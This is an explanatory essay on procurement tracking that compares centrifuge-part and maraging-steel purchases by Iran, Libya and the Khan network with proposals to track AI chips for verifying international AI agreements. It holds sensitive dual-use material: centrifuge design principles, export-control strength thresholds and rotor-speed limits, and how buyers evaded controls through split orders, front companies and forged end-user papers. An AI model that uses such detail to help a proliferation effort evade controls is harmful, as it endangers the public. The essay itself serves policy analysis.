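# Centrifuge Parts and AI Chips: What Tracking Purchases Can Reveal

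## How watching purchases can reveal a hidden program

Procurement tracking means inferring or checking an activity from records of what people order, sell and ship for it. Its best-known use is on uranium enrichment, which turns natural uranium into reactor fuel or, carried further, into the explosive material of a nuclear bomb. A state can hide an enrichment plant inside an ordinary-looking building, but it usually has to buy special metals, magnets, motors and machine tools from foreign firms, and those firms keep records. In the 1980s, Iraqi purchasing agents left a trail of such records in Europe and elsewhere. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the trail led intelligence analysts to suspect that Iraq was making progress on centrifuges, but the program's full scope became known only after the 1991 Gulf War, when international inspectors could investigate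 on the ground.

Some researchers now hope to verify compliance with a future international agreement on AI in a similar way, by tracking the specialized chips that companies use to train AI models and the machines that make those chips. How much the nuclear experience helps depends on what the goods are, who sells them and what else people use them for.

### The gas centrifuge and its parts

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of one element with slightly different weights. Less than one percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that fuels reactors and bombs, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Uranium is usually enriched to 3 to 5 percent uranium-235 for a power reactor and about 90 percent for a weapon, according to Oelrich and Barzashka's *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*. The isotopes behave alike in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate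 them by their small difference in weight.

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a hollow tube that turns at very high speed in a vacuum. The heavier molecules crowd slightly more toward the wall, and a slow circulation along the tube carries gas richer in uranium-235 to one end and depleted gas to the other. One machine achieves little, so a plant links many into a cascade, in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to raise the flow. Engineers state a centrifuge's output in separative work units (SWU) a year, a measure of enrichment effort. Early European models managed about 1 SWU a year or less, while the best machines of the early 2000s approached 100, so a program working from old designs needs thousands of machines.

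A centrifuge's output rises steeply with the speed of its spinning tube, the rotor, and in proportion to the rotor's length. A rotor can spin faster if its material is strong relative to its density, so builders look for certain aluminum alloys, carbon fiber or maraging steel, a very strong nickel steel that export rules control above a set strength. A long rotor bends and vibrates as it passes through certain speeds, and bellows, flexible rings that join shorter tubes into a long one, help it get past them. A pivot bearing supports the rotor from below, and ring magnets steady its upper end without touching it. A high-speed motor, driven by a variable-frequency power supply, turns the rotor. Each of these parts has its own makers and market, so analysts can watch for the parts even when nobody is openly selling the whole machine.

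Watching purchases is useful because a finished centrifuge plant is hard to detect. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, put the power use of a typical centrifuge plant at about 160 watts per square meter, comparable to a food-service building. The older gaseous-diffusion plants needed 10,000. Infrared cameras cannot pick out a centrifuge plant, and it leaks so little gas that sensors more than a few kilometers away detect nothing. Air sampling can help confirm a suspected site, but it is not a practical way to search a whole country.

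### AI chips, from die to data center

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. People commonly measure the capacity of mixed hardware in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 chip. A design firm such as Nvidia sends its design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The foundry uses lithography machines to print the circuits on a silicon wafer, and each wafer yields many small pieces called dies. A packaging plant mounts the processor die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. A server builder then fits several chips into a server along with ordinary processors and networking equipment. Racks of connected servers form a cluster, and a data center supplies the cluster with power and cooling.

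AI chips can change hands several times between the factory and the data center. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers buy directly from the chip designer, some buy from server builders such as Dell, Lenovo or Super Micro, and others go through distributors and resellers. There are only a few large distributors, but there are many small resellers spread around the world.

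A secret centrifuge program typically collects parts and assembles the machines at home, so an analyst looks for a combination of orders that suggests centrifuges. AI chips arrive as finished products, ready to use once connected, so the analyst has to track units of one well-known item. The purchases look more like a centrifuge program's only when a state sets out to make its own chips, because it then needs lithography machines, memory and other inputs.

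Small clusters of AI chips, like centrifuge plants, are hard to spot from outside. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) calculate that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is usually recognizable in satellite images, but that 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter shipping container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

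### From an order to a piece of evidence

Manufacturers' sales staff are often the first to notice a suspicious order, because they receive inquiries from would-be proliferators before anyone else does. For this reason, Fitzpatrick (2007), in the speech *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*, urged the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear facilities, to widen its contacts with industry. Customs officers see export and import declarations, banks see payments, and intelligence services may learn of a deal from an informant or an intercepted message. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose using customs and bank data in much the same way for AI. Governments would look for a surge of advanced chips into a region, far beyond what its declared data centers need, and would require banks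 to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware.

An inquiry alone proves little, so an analyst next checks whether the buyer's stated use requires an alloy as strong, or a machine as precise, as the one requested. The analyst also checks whether the quantity fits that use, since an order may suit a laboratory or a plant with thousands of machines. With AI chips, the analyst learns less from the specification, because a hospital network and a weapons laboratory can order the same model, and must rely more on the quantity and the customer.

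The next check is whether the end user, the organization that will finally use the goods, exists, needs them for its business, and will keep them. Fitzpatrick describes how buyers have defeated this check. Iraq set up front companies across Europe to pose as end users, and the network of the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan systematically falsified end-user certificates. Avellar and Grunewald propose comparable checks for chips, including comparing the declared use with the customer's line of business, which they rate as having low effectiveness. An odd specification, a large quantity or an obscure buyer is reason enough to ask questions, but a finding usually requires several of these together or a site visit.

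Much of this information exists because the law requires sellers to apply for a license to export certain goods. Control lists name these goods and define them by technical thresholds. The IAEA publishes a "trigger list" of nuclear items, and the United States lists advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them. Clear thresholds make the rules easier for sellers to follow, but they also let buyers plan purchases that stay below them. Fitzpatrick reports that Pakistan sought unfinished pieces that the rules did not necessarily cover. Iraq split its purchases into orders smaller than the quantity that would have triggered controls.

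Catch-all controls address that weakness by requiring a license even for an unlisted item when the exporter knows or suspects a forbidden use. But they depend on what the exporter knows, and an exporter who profits from the sale has a reason not to ask. American rules therefore require exporters to inquire when they see certain warning signs, or "red flags", and Avellar and Grunewald note that exporters may not deliberately keep themselves ignorant.

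A U.S. rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, combines the two ideas (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). It covers listed chips, but the license requirement depends on whether the exporter knows that a data center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries. If the data center cannot or will not supply enough information about its customers, the exporter must resolve that red flag before going ahead.

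Khan's dealings with Libya show what a trail of purchases can look like and how long it can run. He had copied centrifuge blueprints while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s, and he built a buying network for Pakistan's own weapons program before he began to sell. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) recounts that Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges of Pakistan's P2 type from him in the late 1990s. Each machine had roughly 100 components, so the order required about a million parts, and the network arranged for companies and workshops outside Pakistan to make them. It also supplied equipment for a Libyan factory, much of it from Europe, that was "not necessarily on the nuclear dual-use list" but would have been adequate for the job. P2 parts began to arrive in December 2002. In October 2003 American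 and British intelligence agencies, working with Italian and German authorities, diverted the German-registered ship *BBC China* to Italy on its way to Libya and seized the centrifuge parts aboard. Libya gave up the program that December, before it had received any maraging-steel rotor tubes or bellows under the order. This success came late, though Western agencies had been watching Khan since the 1970s and by the late 1990s had indications that he was helping Iran and North Korea.

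### Denial, interdiction and verification

Taking parts off a ship is interdiction, which means stopping a particular shipment that is already under way. People often confuse it with denial and verification. Denial is the attempt to keep goods from a buyer in the first place, mostly through export controls. Verification is checking whether a state is keeping a promise.

Supply controls can succeed without stopping every sale. In Fitzpatrick's account, they work by raising costs and risks until most suppliers no longer find the trade worthwhile. American policy on AI chips has this aim. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, presented its November rule as a way to stop companies from getting around limits on shipped chips by renting the same computing power abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the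 rule extends license requirements to five more countries because of the risk that goods will be diverted from their declared destination. The same month, the United States and nine partners pledged to act together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Interdiction requires more specific intelligence, since officials must know which vessel to stop and when. Fitzpatrick listed it last among his recommendations, for cases when "all else fails".

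Verification has a different measure of success. Wood and colleagues describe nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's inspection system, as deterrence through timely detection. Inspectors try to find a violation early enough for governments to respond, rather than prevent it. Wasil and colleagues apply this idea to AI and ask for early and reliable warnings.

The same document can serve all three aims in different ways. For example, a licensing official looking at an export license for 1,000 AI chips wants to know whether to refuse it, a customs service wants to know which flight carries the chips, and a treaty inspector wants to know whether 1,000 chips later turn up in a declared data center. The inspector's task is the most demanding in one respect, because it requires a complete account. An export-control office benefits from catching even some illegal sales, but an inspector who has caught half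 of them still cannot say that a country has no hidden cluster.

Export controls can also make verification harder by pushing a country to make its own parts or chips, which leaves fewer sales records abroad. When controls tightened in the late 1970s, Fitzpatrick notes, Pakistan turned to buying individual components and making as much as possible at home. Something similar may be happening with chips. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it may buy under license, as Chinese firms try to build their own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. However, Bessent was defending his government's policy, and weak orders can have other causes.

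The word "verification" adds to the confusion, because Avellar and Grunewald use it for finding out whether someone has broken export controls, which is a check on denial. They suggest the same methods could later help monitor AI agreements. The tools would probably transfer, and an agreement might even remove an obstacle they describe, which is that following chips through foreign companies' records is impractical unless the governments concerned have agreed to cooperate.

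Tracking purchases would do little to verify what the United States and China have agreed on so far. In November 2026 their leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this will work. Sales records could hardly show who gives the orders in a command center. VOA reported that a planned channel for reporting serious AI incidents was not yet operating in mid-November.

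Purchase records matter for agreements that limit or register computing power. Some proposed agreements cap the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. The most detailed draft, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. Other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set the ban at 10^25 or 10^27. A different kind of rule requires states to declare large clusters or place them under inspection. The same draft includes a rule of this kind, under which nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of H100s in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Scher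 and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

A rough calculation shows how the two rules support each other. If one H100 sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, 16 of them need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while 10,000 need three days. A record of who bought how many chips can therefore help identify who could break the training cap, but not who has broken it. The record is closer to direct evidence for the cluster rule, because holding the chips is itself the violation.

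### Five properties that decide what a purchase reveals

A purchase can reveal a hidden program or almost nothing about the buyer, depending mostly on how specialized the good is, how much is bought, how few suppliers sell it, how much legitimate civil demand there is for it, and how easily it can be traced.

Specificity is how strongly the purchase of an item points to the activity of concern. Suppose two secret programs and 2,000 ordinary firms each order a certain pump in the same year. Each order then has about a one in a thousand chance of coming from a secret program. If only two ordinary firms order it, the chance is one in two, and every order is worth checking. Oelrich and Barzashka note that the power supplies for centrifuge motors have limited industrial uses, which allows some monitoring, while much of the equipment for producing uranium hexafluoride is common throughout the chemical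 industry. Specificity also depends on which commitment is being verified. Buying 5,000 AI chips is weak evidence of a forbidden training run, but if all large clusters must be monitored, having those chips in an undeclared building is itself a violation.

Volume is the quantity that the activity requires. The larger it is, the more orders there are for somebody to notice. If each order independently has a 1 percent chance of drawing attention, ten orders give about a 10 percent chance that at least one does, and 100 orders give 63 percent. Real orders are not independent, since a single careful middleman may handle all of them, but more orders still raise the chance of discovery. Libya's million parts put the Khan network at greater risk of discovery than the two sample P2 machines it shipped in 2000. In AI, frontier training takes thousands of chips, whereas a buyer could exceed a 16-chip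 limit with a few servers.

When few companies make an item, investigators have fewer places to watch, and a buyer refused by one maker has few alternatives. AI chips look favorable in this respect because a single foundry, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). The advantage shrinks further down the supply chain, where many small resellers sell the chips.

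Legitimate civil demand is the ordinary, lawful trade in an item. It lowers specificity by surrounding a suspicious order with innocent ones, and it gives a state an excuse if the order is detected. Any state that has or plans reactors can say it wants its own fuel supply. Critics reply that buying fuel abroad is cheaper, but Wood and colleagues calculate that enrichment at three times the market price would add less than 10 percent to the cost of nuclear power, a modest premium for independence. A plant sized for one commercial reactor could also produce enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year. Demand for AI chips is mainly civil. A 2026 briefing from Uppsala University contrasts them with the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use, so finding it is proof of a weapon, whereas the same cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons.

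Traceability is how well someone can follow an individual item from its maker to its present location, even long after the sale. A bar of steel loses any marking once a workshop has machined it, but AI hardware carries serial numbers that an inspector can compare with shipping and inventory records. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would test the chain of custody, the unbroken record of who has held an item, on random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Sampling keeps the work manageable and can still expose large losses. If 5 percent of a country's chips have gone missing, a random check of 100 has a better than 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that tracking chips from the factory onward would be more effective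 than searching for undeclared data centers. Avellar and Grunewald warn that companies can forge documents and conceal who owns them, so paper records alone would not suffice. Tracking from the factory also misses chips sold before the records began, and every agreement would begin with millions of those already in use.

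## Maraging steel and centrifuge rotors

Centrifuge rotors need stronger materials than most industries use, so analysts looking for secret enrichment plants watch who buys them. Maraging steel has long seemed one of the best materials to track because few companies make the strongest grades, governments restrict their export, and a plant with thousands of steel rotors would need many tons. Iran has repeatedly tried to buy the steel abroad. Its record shows how much tracking a material can reveal, and how a change in centrifuge design can make that tracking less informative.

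### How a strength limit turns steel into a listed good

Mills deliver maraging steel fairly soft. A workshop cuts it to shape and then makes it far stronger by heating it for several hours, a treatment known as aging. Engineers measure this strength as ultimate tensile strength, the greatest pull per unit of area that a material withstands before it breaks, usually in gigapascals (GPa). According to *Maraging steels*, a data sheet from the French producer Aubert & Duval, aging at 480°C raises the strength of one grade from 1.07 GPa to 1.85 GPa.

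The control limit for steel in centrifuge rotors is a strength of 1.95 GPa. It appears in *Appendix B to Part 110*, a list of centrifuge parts that exporters may not ship without a license from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The rule covers steel "capable of" this strength, so exporters cannot avoid it by shipping a part before aging.

Officials can tell roughly from a steel's grade whether it is above the limit. The grade number is the steel's tensile strength in thousands of pounds per square inch, as the U.S. Department of Energy explains in a guide to recognizing controlled materials. Grade 350, at about 2.4 GPa, is well above the limit, and the French steel, a Grade 250, is below it. Grade 300 is harder to classify. Its nominal strength is about 2.07 GPa, but the British maker Liberty Steel guarantees only 1.93 GPa in *Aerospace Maraging 300* (2021), so one batch of the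 same product could be above the limit and another below it.

Separate American rules cover the raw steel, with one entry aimed at missiles and another at nuclear uses. The Department of Energy notes that most maraging steel is strong enough to fall under one or the other, so it advises officials to focus on the shape and size of the piece. Pieces that measure 75 millimeters or less in every direction are exempt.

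The NRC's list combines strength and size in a similar way. An exporter needs a license for an end cap, the disc that closes the top or bottom of a rotor, if it is 75 to 650 millimeters across, made of one of the listed strong materials, and intended for a centrifuge. Rotor tubes have the same diameter range, with walls up to 12 millimeters thick. A steel disc 150 millimeters across is an ordinary machine part that thousands of workshops could make. The list covers it only when it has a combination of strength, dimensions and purpose that few other products share. An official can check the strength and dimensions against a certificate or a sample, but has to know something about the buyer to judge the purpose.

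The strength limits make sense given the physics of a spinning tube. When a thin tube spins, the stress in its wall equals the material's density multiplied by the square of the wall's speed. The tube breaks when that stress reaches the material's strength, so the highest possible speed is the square root of strength divided by density. Steel with a strength of 1.95 GPa and a density of about 8,100 kilograms per cubic meter could reach about 490 meters per second, and an aluminum alloy at its listed limit of 0.46 GPa could reach about 400. The list also covers strong fibers such as carbon fiber. Their limit works out to about 860 meters per second for the bare fiber, though the resin that binds fibers into a tube lowers the figure.

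Builders stay below these speeds for safety. Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013), in *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*, list speeds of 330 to 350 meters per second for the aluminum rotors of Iran and Pakistan, about 450 for maraging steel, and 650 for the carbon-fiber rotors of a European commercial machine. To build faster centrifuges than aluminum allows, a program therefore has to obtain the kinds of steel or carbon fiber that governments control.

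According to *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021), Iran has reportedly tried many times to get high-strength aluminum and maraging steel despite sanctions, sometimes seeking material specified below the control limits.

### Who makes the steel and who else buys it

Most buyers of maraging steel use it for purposes unrelated to uranium. Aubert & Duval lists uses in aircraft structures, fasteners, rocket motor bodies and the hooks that bring aircraft to a halt when they land on a carrier. Liberty Steel adds drive shafts and slat tracks, the rails that guide movable panels on the front of a wing. Toolmakers also use the steel. An order from an aircraft manufacturer is therefore unremarkable, but the same order from a trading company with no factory needs an explanation. Even a secret military order may be for missiles rather than centrifuges.

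Public figures on the producers are poor, and the most specific ones come from a seller of market research. MarketPublishers' *Global Maraging Steel Market 2025 by Manufacturers, Regions, Type and Application* attributes more than 90 percent of the market to nine companies based in Japan, China, the United States, France, Austria and Brazil. It puts Japan's share of supply at nearly 35 percent and China's at about 22 percent. These shares cover all grades, and the nine companies do not include Liberty Steel, so the figures give only a rough idea of who could supply a centrifuge program. Probably fewer firms can make Grade 350 reliably. Burkhard and Albright write in *Further Indications of Iran’s Renewed Interest in Maraging Steel* that the steel is difficult to make and that many countries cannot master the process, especially at the quality advanced centrifuges require.

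A short list of producers helps investigators only if the producers' governments cooperate. If nine companies make nearly all the steel but one or two won't answer questions about their customers, a buyer who wants to avoid detection can go to them.

### Iran's centrifuges and the missing steel

The Khan network supplied Iran with two Pakistani designs. The P1 had aluminum rotor tubes joined by maraging-steel bellows, and the faster P2 used maraging steel for both. Iran copied the P1 as its IR-1. When it adapted the P2 into the IR-2m, it replaced the steel tubes with carbon fiber and kept a single steel bellows between them. The IR-4 is nearly the same as the IR-2m but has a carbon-fiber bellows.

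The table below combines Voûte and Lincy's description of the materials with output figures and centrifuge counts from Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025). Iran Watch, a research project that follows Iran's weapons programs, estimated some of the counts from the number of cascades. The figures describe the program just before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

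| Model | Rotor tubes | Bellows | Output, SWU a year | Installed at declared sites, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | Aluminum | Maraging steel | about 0.8 | 7,260 |
| IR-2m | Carbon fiber | Maraging steel | about 4–5 | 7,060 |
| IR-4 | Carbon fiber | Carbon fiber | about 4–5 | 4,321 |
| IR-6 | Carbon fiber | Originally carbon fiber; Iran had made metal ones by 2021 | 6–10 | 3,256 |

None of the four has a steel rotor tube, but the first two need steel bellows. By August 2013 Iran had installed six large cascades (about 1,000 centrifuges) of IR-2m machines at its main enrichment plant and had begun preparing for twelve more. Production then stopped for years. Burkhard and Albright report that this led to speculation that Iran had run out of maraging steel for the bellows.

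The inference is plausible but uncertain. Iran also had political reasons to stop, because it was negotiating over its nuclear program from 2013, and the agreement it reached in 2015 allowed it to use the IR-2m only for research until 2019. A steel shortage also does not explain why Iran built so few IR-4s, which need no steel bellows. It had only about 500 installed in August 2021. Carbon-fiber bellows may have caused problems too, which would fit with Iran's later decision to make metal bellows for the IR-6.

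Those metal bellows are the best clue Burkhard and Albright found in 2021 that Iran had renewed its interest in maraging steel. The IAEA confirmed that Iran had made them, and Iran's atomic energy organization showed them in a video. Neither identified the metal, but maraging steel is the most logical choice for a bellows. Burkhard and Albright also cite a Persian translation of a British textbook on maraging steel, which an Iranian university advertised with a reference to the nuclear industry, but this is weak evidence because universities translate many textbooks. They concluded that it was not publicly known whether Iran could make high-grade steel or had found a new foreign supplier.

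Production of the IR-2m then resumed on a large scale. Iran had 7,060 machines in May 2025, about 6,000 more than in August 2021, and each needs a steel bellows. Iran may have bought the steel, made it or taken it from an old stock. Voûte and Lincy mention that several Iranian organizations run production lines for maraging steel, though these lines do not necessarily make a grade fit for centrifuges. Inspectors could not easily find out where the steel came from, because Iran has not let the IAEA monitor centrifuge production since early 2021. Intelligence agencies may know more than they have published, but judging from public evidence, an observer who relied on steel purchases would have missed the roughly 6,000 added machines.

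### A buyer meets an undercover agent

A criminal case gives more detail on how Iran sought the steel during the earlier period. The U.S. Department of Justice's July 2012 press release, *Two Indicted for Alleged Efforts to Supply Iran with U.S.-Materials*, describes the charges against Parviz Khaki, an Iranian, and Zongcheng Yi, a businessman in China. Prosecutors alleged that in December 2008 Khaki asked a contact in China to obtain 20 tons of Grade 350 maraging steel from the United States. They said he then discussed the purchase with Yi, who was in touch with an American company.

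In March 2009 Khaki began writing to an undercover federal agent he believed was an illegal exporter. The agent told Khaki that the company could not legally sell him the steel, but that he, the agent, might be able to get it out of the country for a fee. Khaki asked about the price and how to pay. He kept writing for months and at one point acknowledged that they both knew the steel was restricted and dangerous.

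Besides the steel, according to the prosecutors, Khaki wanted 40 tons of rods made of aluminum alloy 7075, which Iran uses for IR-1 rotors. He insisted on American metal because his customer had found the Chinese alloy poor. He also asked for vacuum pumps, pressure gauges and a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms or molecules by weight, and specified that it was for analyzing isotopes in uranium hexafluoride gas. Iran Watch's *Parviz Khaki* also lists magnetic tape and magnetic gauging equipment. An aircraft factory might order the aluminum and the steel, and many laboratories buy vacuum pumps, but hardly anyone outside uranium enrichment would want the whole list. Albright and colleagues therefore recommend government watch lists that bring together orders for different goods, so that an official can notice a combination no single seller would see.

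The goods that prosecutors described as delivered were two lathes and some nickel-alloy wire, which went through Hong Kong in June 2009. They did not claim that any of the steel reached Iran. Philippine authorities arrested Khaki in May 2012, while Yi remained at large. These were accusations in an indictment, and both men were presumed innocent.

If the account is accurate, the American government learned within about three months of the first inquiry that an Iranian customer wanted a large amount of a specific steel. Iran's main enrichment plant had been public knowledge since 2002, so this did not uncover a hidden program, but it did suggest that Iran could not yet make enough good steel at home. The size of the order also gives a rough idea of the scale of the plans behind it. Twenty tons would be enough for 10,000 bellows even at 2 kilograms of steel each, a generous estimate that allows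 for waste.

Export controls contributed to this discovery. The company could not sell the steel legally, so Khaki had to look for a smuggler, and someone doing that can easily contact the police by mistake. If the sale had been legal, the order might have looked like any other shipment to a trading firm in China.

In 2019, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Iranian Nuclear Enrichment Network* named seven companies and organizations and five people in Iran, China and Belgium, accusing them of supplying TESA, the Iranian company that makes the country's centrifuges. An Iranian trading firm worked through an office in Belgium, whose director set up another company in China to arrange payments and shipments. A Chinese aluminum producer contracted to sell the network goods worth more than half a million dollars. Some of the goods were on the control list of the Nuclear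 Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, and required advance approval from the UN Security Council.

The Treasury's announcement does not mention maraging steel. Most of the named goods are aluminum, which fits a program that still ran thousands of IR-1s. The announcement also suggests that the market had changed, since Khaki's customer had rejected Chinese aluminum around 2008 but TESA's buyers went to China for it a decade later. Albright and colleagues had warned in 2013 that manufacturers in countries with weaker controls would learn to make more of these goods well. When that happens, the technical limits on the control list stay the same, but buyers can more easily avoid sellers who ask questions.

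### When carbon fiber replaced steel

Carbon fiber made steel purchases a weaker signal because it reduced the amount of steel in each machine. A P2 has steel tubes and bellows, while the steel in an IR-2m is mainly in the bellows, one short ring between two tubes of about 60 centimeters each. Again assuming 2 kilograms per bellows, the 6,000 machines that Iran added after August 2021 would need 12 tons, spread over almost four years. A buyer could divide that into small lots, and a modest stockpile or a small domestic furnace could replace foreign purchases altogether. An all-fiber machine such as the IR-4 needs no steel bellows, although Voûte and Lincy expect some smaller rotor parts, such as end caps, to remain metal.

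The change also gave investigators new goods to look for. A fiber rotor requires high-grade fiber, resin to bind it, and a filament-winding machine, which wraps the fiber around a form to make a tube. Iran claimed in 2011 to produce its own carbon fiber, but Voûte and Lincy report that it kept seeking high-grade fiber and winding machines abroad until at least 2013. *Treasury Targets Multiple Procurement Networks Supporting Iran’s Proliferation-Sensitive Programs*, issued by the U.S. Department of the Treasury in 2024, names buyers who had obtained resin and hardener for TESA.

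These goods point to centrifuges less clearly than Grade 350 steel does. Aircraft, wind turbines and sports equipment all contain carbon fiber, and epoxy resin is even more common. Iran's missile program also needs both materials. The 2024 announcement also covered a Turkish company that had supplied carbon fiber to Iran's defense ministry, and a Germany-based buyer of resin for the Revolutionary Guard's missile organization. In May 2026 the U.S. Department of the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese firm that had supplied, or tried to supply, carbon fiber and other aerospace materials worth millions of dollars for the same missile organization. In another action that year, it described carbon fiber as an item Iran wants for missiles and drones.

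An analyst who sees a ton of carbon fiber on its way to Iran therefore cannot tell from the material which program will receive it. The American officials could distinguish the cases because they had traced some orders to TESA and others to the Revolutionary Guard. They relied on the customer's identity, which false papers can hide, whereas a laboratory can measure the grade of a steel.

The most recent sanctions add little about rotors. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*, from August 2026, describes more than 20 companies and people who helped Iran's defense institutions buy equipment for missile development and nuclear research, mostly through Hong Kong and mainland China. The goods it mentions include laser optics and an accelerometer, an instrument used in missile guidance, but no centrifuge materials.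 This omission is weak evidence about whether Iran has been replacing the machines it lost in 2025, because governments publish only the cases they can support and are willing to reveal, and those cases would not cover domestic production.

### Kemp's case against relying on controls

Iran has made progress toward making its own parts, but a state may not need the watched materials at all. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former adviser to the State Department, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly every state could build the basic type of centrifuge developed in the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export controls could keep from it. Such machines are slow and produce little, but a state that wants a few bombs does not have to compete with commercial plants.

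Kemp supports this with the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and with once-secret American and British government studies of the same possibility. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he found 14 countries had succeeded with minimal technical and human resources, at a level many or most developing countries could now match. He said in an interview with MIT News, *3 Questions*, that he and his colleagues had studied 21 programs and spoken to technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. In his view, technology stopped being a real barrier during the 1970s and 1980s, because ordinary industry improved while the tools a centrifuge requires stayed the same.

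*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and it might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

He does see one remaining obstacle, which is knowing how to run a research program. He told MIT News that their own political and bureaucratic institutions had held back Libya and possibly Iraq, and he accepted that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse. Libya fits this view, since it ordered an entire plant from Khan and still had no working one when it gave up.

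Kemp concludes that institutions built to control technology will be inadequate, and that governments may have to return to addressing why states want a bomb. They could reduce the threats that make a state feel insecure, and strengthen the international disapproval that discourages states from seeking nuclear weapons. Peter Jenkins, a former British diplomat writing on the website LobeLog, read this as a call to rebalance policy away from "over-dependence" on supply restrictions, which is milder than a call to abandon them. He also doubted that one article would settle a question that had divided American nuclear experts since 1945.

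### What programs bought, and whether they had to

The most detailed reply came before the 2014 article. Albright and two colleagues responded in 2013 to an earlier paper by Kemp, saying it contained historical errors and understated both the engineering difficulties and the role of foreign help. One of the three, Houston Wood, had written the 2008 study of centrifuges with Kemp and Glaser, so the dispute is among people who know the machines well.

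Albright and colleagues rely mainly on a survey of centrifuge models from developing countries, including Pakistan, Iran, Iraq, Brazil, India and South Africa. All of these programs bought goods abroad. In the 2000s alone, North Korea's known orders included ring magnets, vacuum pumps, epoxy resin, frequency converters and a flow-forming machine, which presses metal into thin-walled tubes. Albright and colleagues consider purely domestic production rare in the past and unlikely for any developing country starting now.

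They also dispute that slow machines offer an easy way around controls. They estimate that producing enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon a year takes about 5,000 SWU. A plant would need 1,000 machines that each produce 5 SWU a year, but 10,000 machines at 0.5 SWU, which was typical of early Soviet models. If each machine has three fast-acting valves, as in Pakistan and Iran, the plant would need 30,000 valves instead of 3,000. A builder who avoids maraging steel therefore has to obtain far more of the other parts. The NRC notes in its list of controlled parts that many of the parts that do not rotate are easy to make from common materials, but a plant requires so many that the quantity can reveal their purpose.

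Albright and colleagues think a state starting without designs or experienced staff would need about ten years to build a plant, and one with both would need seven to ten. Many states took longer. Iran, for example, started in 1985 and did not have its first plant until the early 2000s. All six production cascades in Pakistan's first plant failed within six months.

It is hard to say how much of this delay came from export controls. Voûte and Lincy believe that trade restrictions and sanctions slowed Iran down, but have had less effect as Iran makes more for itself. Other delays had nothing to do with supply. Albright and colleagues describe Iraqi workers who let sand blow through open windows into the machines meant to form rotors, and Iranian technicians whose bare hands left corrosive residue on parts. Iran also lost time by declining part of what Khan offered in 1987. These examples fit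 Kemp's view that organization is now a bigger obstacle than access to goods.

The two sides also count different countries. Kemp's twenty include industrial ones, while the survey by Albright and colleagues is mainly about developing ones, so 14 countries may have succeeded with modest means even if every developing country imported. But they seem to disagree about some individual cases. The MIT News interviewer named Sweden as one of the countries on Kemp's list that had developed centrifuge technology independently. Albright and colleagues say that Sweden worked on centrifuges for ten years, with good funding and excellent staff, and cancelled the program without a functioning prototype. Whether Sweden counts as a success depends on whether the test is mastering the principle or running a plant, which a country would need to enrich uranium for a bomb.

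Whether export controls can prevent a determined state from building centrifuges depends on what it could do if nobody would sell it controlled goods. Pakistan and Iran imported heavily, but this does not show that they had to, because a state may buy what it could have made. Albright and colleagues acknowledge that some countries did this to save money and time and to get more reliable parts. Kemp's argument is strongest on this point. If even a few states with modest industries can build adequate machines from uncontrolled goods, refusing export licenses can delay such states or raise their costs, but it cannot be relied on to stop them.

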